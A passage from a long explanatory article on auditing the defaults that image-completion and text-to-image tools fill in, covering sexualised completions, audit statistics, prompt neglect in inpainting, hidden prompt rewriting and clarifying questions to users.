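6. Write the coding scheme before generating anything. "Bare skin between waist and mid-thigh" and "visible underwear" are things two people can agree on, while "sexy" is not. Choose the baseline and the statistical test at this stage as well.
7. Show raters only the generated part, in random order. A rater who has seen the source will judge the fill by how far it departs from it, and one who can see the face may judge the same neckline differently on a woman. Two people rate each fill independently.

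With 100 volunteers of each gender, three crop heights and ten seeds, this comes to 6,000 fills. At ten seconds per picture, the two raters would need about 33 hours between them.

### Changing one cue at a time

If pictures of women get more revealing fills, the model may associate women with revealing clothes, or it may be responding to something else in those photographs, such as a bare shoulder. A tester can separate these explanations by changing one cue and rerunning the same seeds. For example, the tester could add a strip of lapel to the T-shirt, replace the wall with a beach, or put a different head on the same shoulders.

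Odds are a better measure of the effect than percentages. Take the lapel from the earlier worked example, with its 20-to-1 evidence for formal clothes, and suppose that a plain crop gets a revealing fill 30% of the time for women and 6% for men. Adding the lapel lowers the rates to 2.1% and 0.3%. The odds of a revealing fill are still 6.7 times as high for women, even though the gap has shrunk from 24 percentage points to less than two. The lapel was strong evidence in both cases, but it did not change the model's different expectations for men and women. If the lapel had barely moved either rate, the tool would be failing to use visible evidence, like the pasting method that gave a black-haired woman blond hair.

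Cropping never removes all the context. A woman's face against a blank wall still shows her apparent gender, age and race, so the audit measures what the model fills in by default for portraits of women, which differs from its prior over all pictures.

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-cue method to objects generated from text alone. Its audit, SODA, compares pictures from a neutral prompt ("car, one product only, no people") with pictures from the same prompt plus a group ("car for women"). Three models each generated 20 pictures for every combination of nine prompts and five kinds of object, 2,700 in total. GPT-4o recorded eight attributes of each picture, such as colour and body type. SODA then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each group's pictures and the neutral ones, which is zero when two sets have the same mix of attributes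 and grows as the mixes overlap less.

On average, the neutral pictures were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.235) and white people (0.261), and furthest from those for elderly people (0.328). Choi and colleagues conclude that a neutral prompt implicitly means a middle-aged, white customer. The evidence on age is reasonable, but the evidence on race is thin, because the scores for Asian people (0.268) and Black people (0.278) were close to the score for white people. With only 20 pictures per prompt, chance produces some divergence. In one comparison that scored 0.175, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 23% of the time.

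SODA also shows why the coding scheme should be set before looking at the outputs. For each combination of model and object, GPT-4o looked at 18 of the 180 pictures and picked four attributes that could tell the groups apart. Those 18 pictures then counted towards the results. Measuring differences in a set that includes the pictures used to choose the attributes makes the differences look larger than they are.

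### The baseline decides the verdict

A rate means little without a baseline to compare it with. Suppose an audit finds that 60% of the fills below women's office portraits show a skirt or dress and 40% show trousers. The table gives invented figures for four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Skirts and dresses | Verdict on the tool's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The uncropped photographs | 40% | 20 points too high |
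| Similar pictures in the training data | 70% | 10 points lower than the data |
| Women who work in offices in that country | 30% | Twice the real share |
| Equal shares of the two options | 50% | Slightly uneven |

The uncropped photographs are the natural baseline for a completion tool, while audits of pictures generated from text alone have no equivalent. They also let the tester check for symmetric errors, as in the experiment with cats and dogs. A tool with no bias toward either garment turns about as many pairs of trousers into skirts as skirts into trousers. The result still depends on whom the tester photographed.

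Comparing a model's outputs with its training data shows whether the model exaggerates what it learned, but the result depends on which training pictures count as similar. Seshadri and colleagues' estimate of gender amplification fell by about two thirds when they changed how they selected those pictures. Population figures are available for occupations, but there are hardly any for details such as necklines. None of the four baselines measures what the user wanted.

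Equal shares are the easiest baseline to use because they require no outside data. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that most of those that classified the people in generated pictures reported how far the groups were from parity. A common way to turn this into a score is

score = 1 − H/H_max

where H is the entropy of the results, a measure of how evenly they spread over the options, and H_max is its value when the shares are equal. A model that draws 70% male doctors scores 0.12, even in a country where 70% of doctors are men, while one that draws equal numbers scores a perfect 0. For clothes this baseline can be absurd. A tool that gave a quarter of women trousers, a quarter skirts, a quarter swimwear and a quarter underwear would also score 0.

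### What 21 out of 40 can support

In Steed and Caliskan's iGPT test, 21 of 40 completions for women were revealing, compared with 3 of 40 for men. If all the completions were independent, the 95% intervals would run from roughly 37% to 67% for women and from 3% to 20% for men, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The intervals are far apart, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

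But the completions came from only five faces per gender, with eight completions each. Completions of one face share whatever that crop shows, such as a bare collarbone, so the second tells the tester less than the first. The *within-face correlation* ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 if completions of the same face are no more alike than those of different faces, and 1 if all eight always agree. For n completions in groups of m, the effective sample size is

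n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The paper doesn't report ρ. If it was 0.5, the effective sample size for each gender was 40/4.5, or about 9. The intervals then widen to 24–79% for women and 1–40% for men. They overlap, but this doesn't rule out a difference, because the interval for the 45-point gap runs from about 2 to 72 points.

A permutation test avoids having to guess ρ. Ten faces can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and if gender made no difference, each division would be equally likely to be the one that separates the women from the men. Suppose every woman's face produced more revealing completions than any man's. Then only the actual division gives women a lead this large, so the probability of getting such a lead by chance is 1/252, or 0.4%. At the other extreme, if three of the women's faces produced all 21 revealing completions and the other two none, 21 divisions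 give a lead at least as large, and the probability is 8.3%. Every other way of distributing the totals among the faces gives a probability between these two. The paper gives only the totals, so the exact probability can't be calculated.

So iGPT probably did sexualise women's portraits more than men's, at least for faces like these. The revealing completions of women were not a fluke either, since even the wider interval starts at 24%. We know very little about the size of the gap, and we can't draw conclusions about Photoshop from any calculation on ten faces.

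Running iGPT longer would not have helped much, because with ρ at 0.5, even a thousand completions of each face would have given an effective sample of just under 10. Two completions of each of 200 faces would have given about 267 with far less computing. An auditor should therefore put most of the budget into adding people, while keeping enough seeds per photograph to tell a default from a one-off. In the design above, 100 volunteers with ten seeds each give an effective sample of about 180 per gender at each crop height, enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about seven percentage points.

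### Measuring associations without generating pictures

The completions were a side study in Steed and Caliskan's paper. Their main method, the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers like those CLIP produces, and generates no pictures. It adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts.

The test takes two sets of pictures to compare, X and Y (say, men and women), and two sets of attributes, A and B (say, careers and family). For any picture w in X or Y, the first step is

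s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

Here a and b run over the pictures in A and B, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is high when two embeddings point in similar directions. A positive s means that the model places w closer to careers than to family. The effect size is then

d = [average s over X − average s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

For careers and family, iGPT's d was 0.62, meaning men's pictures were closer to careers by 0.62 standard deviations. Reshuffling the pictures between X and Y shows how often chance would produce a gap this large. The researchers also checked the test for false alarms. Of 1,000 random regroupings of pictures of insects, flowers, and pleasant and unpleasant things, 1.2% were significant at the 1% level, close to the 1% expected by chance.

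The result depends heavily on the pictures. With six pictures of European Americans and six of African Americans, iGPT seemed to associate the African Americans more with pleasant things (d = −0.62, not significant). With 40 pictures of white people and 40 of Black people, the result reversed and became large and significant (d = 1.16).

For completion tools, the bigger weakness is that an association can be present inside a model but absent from its output, or the other way round. Steed and Caliskan took their embeddings from a middle layer of iGPT, where embeddings carry the most information about objects. The features iGPT uses to predict the next pixel showed very little significant bias, yet the completions built from those predictions were sexualised. An auditor who tested only those features would probably have cleared the model.

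### Looking for defaults that nobody listed

Most audits of image generators run fixed prompts many times and use software to label the gender, age or skin tone of the people in the images. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it only detects patterns in attributes chosen in advance. Such an audit would have missed the moon that Adobe's Remove function put in an empty sky.

*OpenBias* (2024) describes a pipeline that generates its own list of features to check. A language model reads a caption and proposes features that the caption leaves open, with possible values for each. An image generator makes pictures from the caption with ten different seeds, a vision model records which values appear, and an entropy score measures how unevenly they are distributed. The pipeline can score a feature such as gender for one caption or pool it over many. Its most common value matched human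 judges' in 67% of cases.

The language model proposes features from the words alone, so it can miss what the pictures have in common. In an example from *MineTheGap* (2025), the caption was "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket". *OpenBias* proposed the type of animal and the material of the basket, discarded both because the caption already specified them, and found no bias. It also overlooked that another caption produced pictures that showed only a pair of socks. *AutoDebias* (2025), a competing method that looks at the pictures, reports 91.6% accuracy in detecting biases on its own benchmark, compared with 31.1% for *OpenBias*. Human annotators had picked images for that benchmark that contained only the target biases, and some of those biases, such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, were of a kind that *OpenBias* was not built to find.

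Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, combine an automatic list with changes of a single cue. GPT-3 reads a prompt such as "a philosopher", proposes features that might be biased, and writes a variant of the prompt for each value, such as "a female philosopher". The image generator draws 48 pictures per prompt. A vision model lists what they contain, and the program compares the original pictures with each variant's:

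CAS = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

In this formula, w and w′ are the number of times a concept appears in each of the two sets. Suppose the original prompt gives 40 men and 8 women, and each variant gives 48 people of the gender it names. Counting gender alone, the original's similarity is 40/56, or 0.71, to the male variant and 8/88, or 0.09, to the female variant. TIBET's bias score is the average distance of these similarities from their mean, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is 0.62 in this example and would be 0 if the original prompt gave 24 men and 24 women.

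A generator can also score 0 by failing to follow the prompt. If "a female philosopher" produced the same bearded men as "a philosopher", the original pictures would be equally similar to every variant, and the score would indicate no bias. SODA has the same problem. Stable Diffusion's objects changed least when the prompt named a group, and Choi and colleagues suspect this is because it follows prompts less well.

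Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, deal with this by asking two questions separately. Does the model vary a feature when the prompt leaves it open, and can it produce a particular value on request? For each attribute a, such as "wooden" for a table, they compute

S(a) = average score for a − average score for the alternatives

The scores are a vision model's estimated probabilities that a picture shows the attribute. The Does-it score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S(a) over pictures from prompts that leave the feature open. The Can-it score is the average of S(a) over pictures from prompts that ask for a. All four models tested drew mostly wooden tables by default, but some could draw glass ones on request. All four showed prompt neglect when asked for a bed without pillows, as they tended to draw the pillows anyway.

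Raising one model's guidance from 2 to 7.5 lowered its Does-it score from 0.839 to 0.802, meaning it varied less without instructions, and raised its Can-it score from 0.261 to 0.315, meaning it followed instructions better. For a version of the same model trained on a public dataset, the researchers also scored the training pictures. The scores for individual attributes correlated at 0.85 with those of the generated pictures. One exception was flying birds, which were fairly common in the training data but rarely appeared unless the prompt asked for them.

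The Does-it score is useful for comparing models on the same list of attributes but hard to interpret on its own. Under its formula, a model that drew only wooden tables would score 0 if the list had two materials and 0.8 if it had ten. Teotia and colleagues also excluded people because they did not want to decide how diverse pictures of people should be.

All these methods start from a written prompt, so they can't be used directly on an outpainting tool with a blank prompt. A tester could have a vision model describe the crop and use the description to propose features, but those features would miss anything the description left out.

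### Reading the choice inside the model

Counting finished pictures shows which details a model filled in, but not when it did so. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained a language model to answer questions about a picture before it is finished. The language model reads the *activations* of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the numbers that pass between the image model's layers while it is still removing noise. They trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 pictures. Many of the questions were about details the prompt had left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a".

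After 6 of the 28 denoising steps, the reader answered 66.6% of such questions correctly, while a vision model shown the blurry image from that step answered 43.5% correctly. So the activations often contain a decision before it is visible in the image. Without any activations, the reader still answered 35.9% correctly, perhaps partly because it had learned what this generator usually draws.

Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while accuracy on colours, clothing and hair improved much more in later steps. Clothing may therefore remain changeable for longer than composition. The experiment used whole pictures generated from prompts, but if the same is true of outpainting, the visible pixels would have more time to influence what someone is wearing.

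Yamamoto and colleagues also checked that what the reader detects affects the picture. They used the reader to rank 1,375 components of the generator by their influence on an attribute, such as the colour of a door. They then replaced the outputs of the top four with outputs from a run where the attribute had a different value. The picture took on the new value in 56% of cases, compared with 7.5% when they replaced the outputs of four randomly chosen components.

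The method has several limits. The researchers tested only one generator, and language models judged the answers without a human check, although a second judge agreed with the first about 90% of the time. A wrong answer may mean that the detail wasn't fixed yet or that the reader failed to find it. Each reader took about nine days to train on one graphics processor and works well only near the step it was trained for. It also needs the generator's internal activations, which Photoshop's users can't get. Even with access, it would show when an open blouse becomes fixed in the image, but not why the model tends to produce one.

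### Errors in the labels

Automatic labels are fairly reliable for simple features of objects. In SODA, a human annotator agreed with 95.4% of GPT-4o's labels in a sample of 270 pictures. Labels are less reliable for people. *OpenBias* compared its vision model with FairFace, a widely used face classifier, and the two agreed on gender in 92.8% of cases, age in 72.3% and race in only 55.9%. FairFace also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Wan and colleagues cite a finding that BLIP-2, a vision model used in several audits, fails to label gender correctly in complicated pictures, such as those with more than one person.

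Better software wouldn't fully solve the problem with race. Wan and colleagues argue that nobody can infer race or ethnicity from an image, and that a generated person has no identity beyond how they look. Auditors can record skin tone or the race viewers perceive, and should say which they used. The outpainting design has an advantage because the volunteers state their own race and gender, and the raters only label clothes.

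For rare content such as nudity, even a good detector can be badly wrong about the rate. Suppose 2% of fills really show nudity, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7% of all fills, more than three times the true rate. If it has that false-alarm rate for women but only 1% for men, it will report 6.7% for women and 2.8% for men when the true rates are equal. A detector that is suspicious of women's bare shoulders could produce this pattern. The tester can correct for it with

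true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

but needs people to check a sample of pictures for each gender, including pictures the detector passed.

### Closed tools that change without notice

A company can update an online model during an audit without telling anyone. Teotia and colleagues used open models for their scoring partly to avoid such changes. Someone auditing Photoshop can't replace it with an open model, but can use an open model to label the fills and keep every image so that others can label them again later.

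The order of the runs also matters. If the tester runs all the women's photographs on Monday and all the men's on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night could look like a gender difference. Running the photographs in random order spreads the effect of any update over both groups. The log should give the date and model version for every run.

Filters are harder to deal with because they hide some of the fills from the tester. Suppose a model produces 30 revealing fills out of 100 and a new filter blocks 25 of them. The tester sees 5 revealing fills among the 75 that remain, or about 7%. That figure correctly describes what users receive, but the model's default is still 30%, and that rate will reappear if the company loosens the filter. Reporting the 25 refusals shows that some fills are missing, but not what they contained.

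A small reference set can reveal changes in the tool during the audit. The tester runs the same 20 crops at the start, in the middle and at the end, with enough seeds to measure their rates. If these rates differ by more than chance would explain, the tool has probably changed, and the tester should analyse the runs from before and after the change separately.

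## Whether instructions and reference images override the default

A user who dislikes what a tool added with a blank prompt will usually type what they want and try again. Inpainting models often neglect the new prompt, even though a request such as "blouse fully buttoned" is strong evidence about the missing part of the picture. Researchers have measured this prompt neglect on a much larger scale than they have measured sexualised fills.

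### Why the surroundings can outweigh the words

Manukyan, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *HD-Painter*, describe two common ways that models neglect the prompt. The model may fill the hole with more background, as if the user had asked it to erase something, or it may complete a nearby object that the mask partly covers. When they asked existing models for a boat next to an animal or flames next to a car, the models drew more of the animal or the car instead.

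Training is probably part of the cause. An inpainting model learns to restore hidden regions of photographs, usually with a caption of the whole picture as its prompt. If the caption is "a boat on a lake" and the hole covers a patch of water, the correct fill is water. After many such examples, the model may learn to give the words little weight. A user who marks a region and types "boat" wants the boat in that region, but the model learned from prompts that usually described the whole picture.

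The shape of the mask also matters. Manukyan and colleagues noticed that when a mask traced a recognisable outline, Stable Diffusion's inpainting model tended to draw whatever fitted the outline instead of what the prompt described. For example, someone who traces a dog and asks for a cushion could get another dog.

Manukyan and colleagues also blame the network's structure. *Cross-attention* layers connect each location in the picture to the words of the prompt. *Self-attention* layers let each location take in information from other locations, giving more weight to those that resemble it, and they don't use the prompt. The researchers suspected that irrelevant surroundings reach the hole this way. HD-Painter therefore changes the self-attention score between a location i inside the hole and a location j outside it:

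new score(i, j) = c_j × old score(i, j)

Here c_j runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well location j matches the prompt. The layer then turns scores into weights by taking exponentials. Suppose the prompt is "boat", and a location in the hole has a score of 3 with a patch of the animal's fur and 1 with a neighbouring location in the hole. The fur then has e³/e¹, or about 7 times, the neighbour's weight. If c for the fur is 0.1, its score drops to 0.3 and it has only about half the neighbour's weight. A visible patch of another boat would have a c close to 1, so its weight would barely change.

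HD-Painter also adjusts the canvas at every step so that attention to the prompt's words falls inside the hole. Adjusting the canvas directly can spoil the picture, because the result may be unlike anything the network was trained on. Some sampling procedures already add a little fresh noise at each step, so HD-Painter replaces that noise with a correction of the same size. Neither change requires retraining.

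To test the method, the researchers took 10,000 examples from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They masked one object in each, used its label as the prompt, and ran a detector to check whether the result contained that kind of object.

| Method | Requested object found |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 inpainting | 51.4% |
| DreamShaper inpainting (the starting point for HD-Painter) | 59.0% |
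| DreamShaper with the canvas adjustment only | 62.7% |
| DreamShaper with the attention change only | 64.2% |
| SmartBrush (the researchers' own reproduction) | 66.4% |
| HD-Painter (both changes) | 67.6% |

HD-Painter thus eliminated about a fifth of the failures. SmartBrush, which retrains the model with object-shaped masks and captions that describe the hidden region, did almost as well. This supports the idea that mismatched captions cause much of the neglect.

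The test was easy in that the prompt always named the object that had really been there, so the surroundings usually fit the request. An unusual object would probably be harder to get, and the paper shows examples of such requests but doesn't measure how often they succeed. However, detectors miss some objects, so part of the remaining 32% may be detector errors.

Newer models can fail in other ways. *HarmonPaint* (2025) compares its method with FLUX, a stronger inpainting model than those in the table. When the prompt was "cat", FLUX drew a cat, but its black colour clashed with the rest of the picture. HarmonPaint's fills also matched their prompts better on average, with a CLIP score of 28.9 against 26.7 for FLUX when the masks followed an object's outline. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which a model inserts an unwanted object, like the moon that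 replaced a dust spot. The accuracy figures in the table describe models from 2023, and current tools probably do better.

### Asking for something rare

In 2025 Jess Smith, an Australian former Paralympic swimmer who was born without part of her left arm, asked ChatGPT to improve her headshot. She uploaded a full-length photo and specified that her left arm was missing from below the elbow. According to the BBC story excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she tried various prompts but kept getting a woman with either two arms or a metal prosthesis. In *When AI Erased My Disability*, Smith writes that AI could make her look polished and professional, or put her on a sunny holiday, but it gave her two arms.

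She had provided both an explicit instruction and a reference photograph, but they weren't enough. In October, after the BBC asked about the problem, she tried again and got an accurate picture. Digital Watch's *A Paralympian’s fight to be seen by AI* mentions reported updates to the model, which may explain the change. We can't tell from one success how often the same request would work.

ChatGPT told Smith that it didn't have enough data. A chatbot can't look through its own training set, so this was a guess, though a plausible one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 training pictures of people shows a missing forearm. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely to accompany one of these pictures as one of the others, it raises the probability of a missing forearm only to about 9%, and it would have to be 100,000 times as likely to raise it to 91%. A model can reliably draw something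 this rare only if it has learned that the wording is almost conclusive evidence for it, and it may not learn this from captions that loosely match their pictures.

Rarity can't be the only obstacle, though. In July 2025 the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked GPT-4o, the model that then generated ChatGPT's pictures, for a rabbit with four ears and a deer with two heads, and got both on the first attempt. Photographs of people with one arm are surely more common than photographs of either animal. Early image generators were notorious for drawing people with the wrong number of limbs, and developers worked to stop this. One possible explanation is that tuning that penalises malformed bodies may also penalise accurate pictures of people with limb differences, but nobody has shown that this happened in ChatGPT.

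*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) reports ChatGPT's results on 18 image requests. ChatGPT had three chances at each, and Davis described what was wrong after every failure. Davis had tried 17 of these requests in November 2024, when ChatGPT failed 11. Eight months later, it failed only four of those 11, plus the one new request. Some of the remaining trouble came from replacing or removing a usual part. An aeroplane with eagle's wings also kept its ordinary wings, and a bicycle requested without wheels had a front wheel at the first attempt. But ChatGPT drew a violin without a bridge, which it had failed to do three times in 2024. Davis chose the requests by hand and made one series of attempts at each, so the results are a good sign of progress but can't reliably estimate a success rate.

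A model can neglect a feature even when it is common. *AI beauty*, a visual experiment, asked several image generators for a woman with a wide nose. Fewer than a quarter of the portraits showed realistically wider features, and many others ignored the request or looked like distorted cartoons. Viewers may disagree about what counts as wide, but many women have wide noses, so a shortage of examples seems a less likely explanation here than for Smith. Preference tuning could contribute. Raising a reward model's score had turned "an unattractive face" into an attractive one, and preference tuning might similarly narrow noses if the people who rated the pictures preferred narrow ones.

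An image model may be able to draw each part of a request but fail on an unusual combination of them. In 2023, Alenichev and colleagues asked Midjourney for Black African doctors treating suffering white children. It could draw each group separately, but when the prompt combined them, the children nearly always came out Black. Charity photographs of white doctors with Black patients are a likely source of this pattern. Even when a model processes every word of such a prompt, it can assign skin colours to the wrong people or produce the usual arrangement.

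None of these tests used a model from 2026, and Davis's results improved so quickly that the older failures are weak evidence of what current tools can draw. In *Working To Solve AI's Disability Bias*, Bowler (2026) still describes AI imagery of disability as narrow and stereotypical. The article is about a campaign by the prosthetics company Ottobock with Microsoft and Hugging Face, and it criticizes how AI generally portrays disabled people. That criticism could remain true even if a request as specific as Smith's now works every time.

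### Wider crops, reference pictures and steering

A wider crop helps even if the model follows instructions poorly, because real pixels replace invented ones. The extra pixels are also evidence about whatever is still missing. A few more centimetres of Laraki's blouse might have shown another closed button, which would have made an open neckline below it less likely. But a wider picture may not exist, or the user may not know that it does.

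A *reference image* is a separate picture that shows the tool what to draw, such as another photograph of Laraki in the same blouse. It can convey details that are hard to describe, like the cut of a collar, but it doesn't specify which details to copy. Smith's photograph showed her arm, and Rona Wang's showed her face. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, more recent editors still changed some people's apparent race, although they had the original portrait. In *Nowość* (2025), the Polish announcement of GPT-Image-1.5, OpenAI promises precise edits that preserve details such as people's appearance. The audit didn't include that model.

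A *negative prompt* lists what should not appear in the picture. The program uses this text in place of the blank prompt in guidance, so each step moves the picture away from what the text describes. This is often safer than writing "no underwear" in the main prompt, because a model that handles negation badly may respond to the word "underwear" alone. Models made this kind of mistake when they drew pillows on beds that were supposed to have none. But a negative prompt only works against problems the user expects, and few people would think to exclude underwear from a conference headshot.

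Negative prompts can also strengthen a default. Stable Diffusion users commonly share lists of negative prompts to paste in for better image quality, and these lists include "ugly" and "missing arms". A user who pastes in such a list while asking for a portrait like Smith's gives the model contradictory instructions. If a product adds the list automatically, the user may never discover the contradiction.

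*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards one description and away from another while the model generates a picture. For a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter", the program chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to push every step towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse. The user's prompt and the starting noise stay the same, so the composition usually changes little.

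In a test of 150 occupations, a result counted as fair if women made up between 46% and 54% of the pictures. Without steering, 64 occupations leaned female and 86 leaned male. With steering, the median of each group fell inside the fair range. The medians don't show how many occupations remained outside that range, and results still varied between occupations. "Dishwasher" was a particular problem because the model often drew the machine. Instructions to show non-binary people also gave unreliable results.

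A weighted coin would give 70% men and 30% women, or any other mix. *FairGen* (2025) describes a later method that also aims to keep to a chosen distribution, and it explicitly leaves the definition of a fair distribution to others. This kind of control suits someone producing a thousand pictures of doctors. For the clinic's leaflet, which needs one woman in her fifties, the user would do better to skip the coin and steer directly towards her.

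Friedrich and colleagues tested only pictures generated from text and left the editing of real photographs to future work. Steering towards "female person" could change an invented firefighter without harming anyone, but if a tool were extending a photograph of a real man, the same steering would push it to give him a body that isn't his. A completion tool would need to correctly identify the features that the visible part of the photograph doesn't show, and steer only those.

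### Text the user never sees

Many products add text to the user's request. In newer image generators, a language model often reads the prompt first, following standing instructions from the developer, called a *system prompt*. These instructions may include filling in details such as colours and positions. The system prompt is part of the image model's context, although the user usually can't read it.

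*Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight image generators, four that use a language model in this way and four that don't. The study used 1,024 prompts, from bare occupations such as "A botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten pictures for each. A vision model classified the pictures by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out anything the prompt had specified. The bias score is 0 when every option has an equal share and 1 when the shares are as unequal as possible. The generators with a language model had higher bias scores on average, but also matched their prompts better. The two groups differ in other ways, including their training data, so this comparison alone can't show that the language model caused the higher bias.

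Adding detail to a prompt does not necessarily solve the problem. In one result, adding a single attribute to an occupation made the other attributes more lopsided. "A female civil engineer", for example, settled the gender but often produced white women with blonde hair. The longer prompt triggered a stronger stereotype for the attributes it left unspecified.

Park and colleagues removed the system prompt to examine its role. In two of the generators, the numbers that represent the prompt then had weaker associations with gender, but the average bias scores for the finished pictures changed only slightly.

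| Instructions to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's system prompt | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| No system prompt | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| FAIRPRO | 0.844 | 0.790 |

These figures suggest that system prompts account for only a little of the bias and that most comes from the models themselves. But changing the system prompt can still help. FAIRPRO, Park and colleagues' remedy, has the language model list the stereotypes a prompt might trigger, then write a new system prompt for that request. The new prompt should vary what the user left open and keep what the user specified, so that if someone asks for a male art teacher, the teacher is still male.

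FAIRPRO lowered the score by 6% for Qwen-Image and 10% for SANA 1.5. Gender and ethnicity improved most, while age hardly changed (from 0.978 to 0.958 in Qwen-Image). The pictures therefore still fell far short of showing each group equally often. The extra step took 5% more computing for Qwen-Image and 23% more for SANA 1.5. Both models did about as well as before on a standard test of following instructions.

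A fixed instruction to be fair did worse than no intervention. On the bare occupation prompts, it raised the score from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA 1.5, whereas FAIRPRO lowered it to 0.804 and 0.746. Rewriting the user's prompt instead of the system prompt made little difference. For example, "A doctor" could become "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still doesn't specify the doctor's gender.

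In July 2022, OpenAI had tried a simpler measure, announcing that DALL-E 2 would produce a more diverse range of people when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender. Users soon tried the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and some of the signs came back with words such as "black" or "female" on them. This suggested that the system was adding these words to the end of the prompt. Adding words changes whom the model draws without any retraining, but the signs show that the image model had no way to distinguish OpenAI's words from the user's.

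Google's Gemini took diversity too far in February 2024, when it drew people of colour in response to requests for German soldiers from 1943. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and said it had failed to allow for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. Users' experiments suggested that Gemini was rewriting their prompts to mention ethnicity and gender. The year and nationality left far less unspecified than "a soldier" would have, but Gemini still treated everything the user hadn't literally said as open.

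FAIRPRO is meant to avoid this by writing separate instructions for each request, but Park and colleagues based their test prompts on occupations. Historical prompts would better test whether it accounts for what users imply as well as what they state.

Hidden rewriting can also leave an ordinary stereotype in place. ChatGPT rewrites requests before passing them to DALL-E 3, and IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT showed romanticised pasture 94% of the time. This figure doesn't separate what the rewriting added from what DALL-E 3 would have drawn anyway, but running the same requests with and without the rewriting would. Hidden text could matter even more in an outpainting tool with a blank prompt, because the model would receive no other words.

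### Asking the user

A tool could also ask what the user wants before it draws anything. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

value = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

where each term assumes that the tool makes the best choice it can. Suppose a tool gives a 70% chance that the user wants a buttoned blouse and 30% that they want an open one, and a fill scores 1 if it matches the user's wish and 0 if it doesn't. Acting now gives 0.7 on average and asking first gives 1, so the question is worth 0.3. A question about the exact shape of a cloud is worth nothing if the user would accept any cloud.

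The calculation uses the tool's own probabilities, which is a weakness when the tool is biased toward its default. If it assigns a 98% probability to the user wanting an open blouse, the same question appears to be worth only 0.02, and the tool won't ask it.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details. For each training example, they hid between 1 and 15 details and had another model turn the rest into an ordinary request. A third model, which had the full description, played the user and answered only what Qwen3-8B asked. Qwen3-8B then wrote a final description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description recovered, so training favored questions that uncovered more of what the simulated user wanted.

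On 78 new photographs, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model 78.2% when each could ask one question per detail. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%. The improvement therefore came from the questions, not from better guessing.

Researchers who study defaults rarely know what the user wanted. In this study they did, and the untrained model's guesses supplied 14.8% of the missing details. The figure comes from written descriptions, so it leaves out details that an image generator might have got right by chance. It was also calculated as if the user wanted every detail of a particular photograph, whereas most people who ask for a picture of a kitchen would accept many kitchens.

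When the trained model could decide when to stop, it usually asked too few questions. Its recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than with one question per hidden detail, depending on the version and on how patient the simulated user was.

The researchers then tested the assistants with 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Participants answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and a round took 440 seconds instead of 534. The trained assistant also improved the pictures more. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match to the photograph, the final picture scored 0.016 higher than one made from the participant's first prompt, compared with 0.009 higher with the untrained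 assistant.

These gains are small, and the study didn't measure whether people liked the pictures more. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers, so fewer questions did not mean less to read and type. Participants could also see the target throughout, whereas someone designing a poster may not know what they want until they see a bad version. Still, the questions brought out things participants had missed in their first prompts, even though those prompts had a median length of 74 words, much longer than most people would type into a phone.

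Even the faster rounds lasted more than seven minutes, which is far too long for a one-click tool. A single short question would take less time, but the time adds up. If users would reject the fill in one of every 50 extended portraits, and a question takes five seconds, asking every time takes users about four minutes for each bad fill it prevents. Many would rather undo the bad fill and run the tool again. A tool could save time by asking only when the risk is high, for example when the crop cuts through a person's body. Offering several fills works a bit like a question, provided that they differ in ways that matter and don't, for example, all show an open blouse. When iOS extends a wallpaper automatically, a question would defeat the purpose.

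When a tool fills a gap without asking, the user saves time, but a bad fill may harm someone else, as it did Laraki. If the tool had asked how Laraki's blouse continued below the crop, the employee at Upscale Conf might not have known, but the question would have given her a reason to look for the original.

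## Whether fine-tuning and data changes override the default

Developers can also try to change the default so that the model fills gaps better without extra input from users. They can do this by choosing the training data or by adjusting the model's weights after training.

### Filtering images and reweighting the rest

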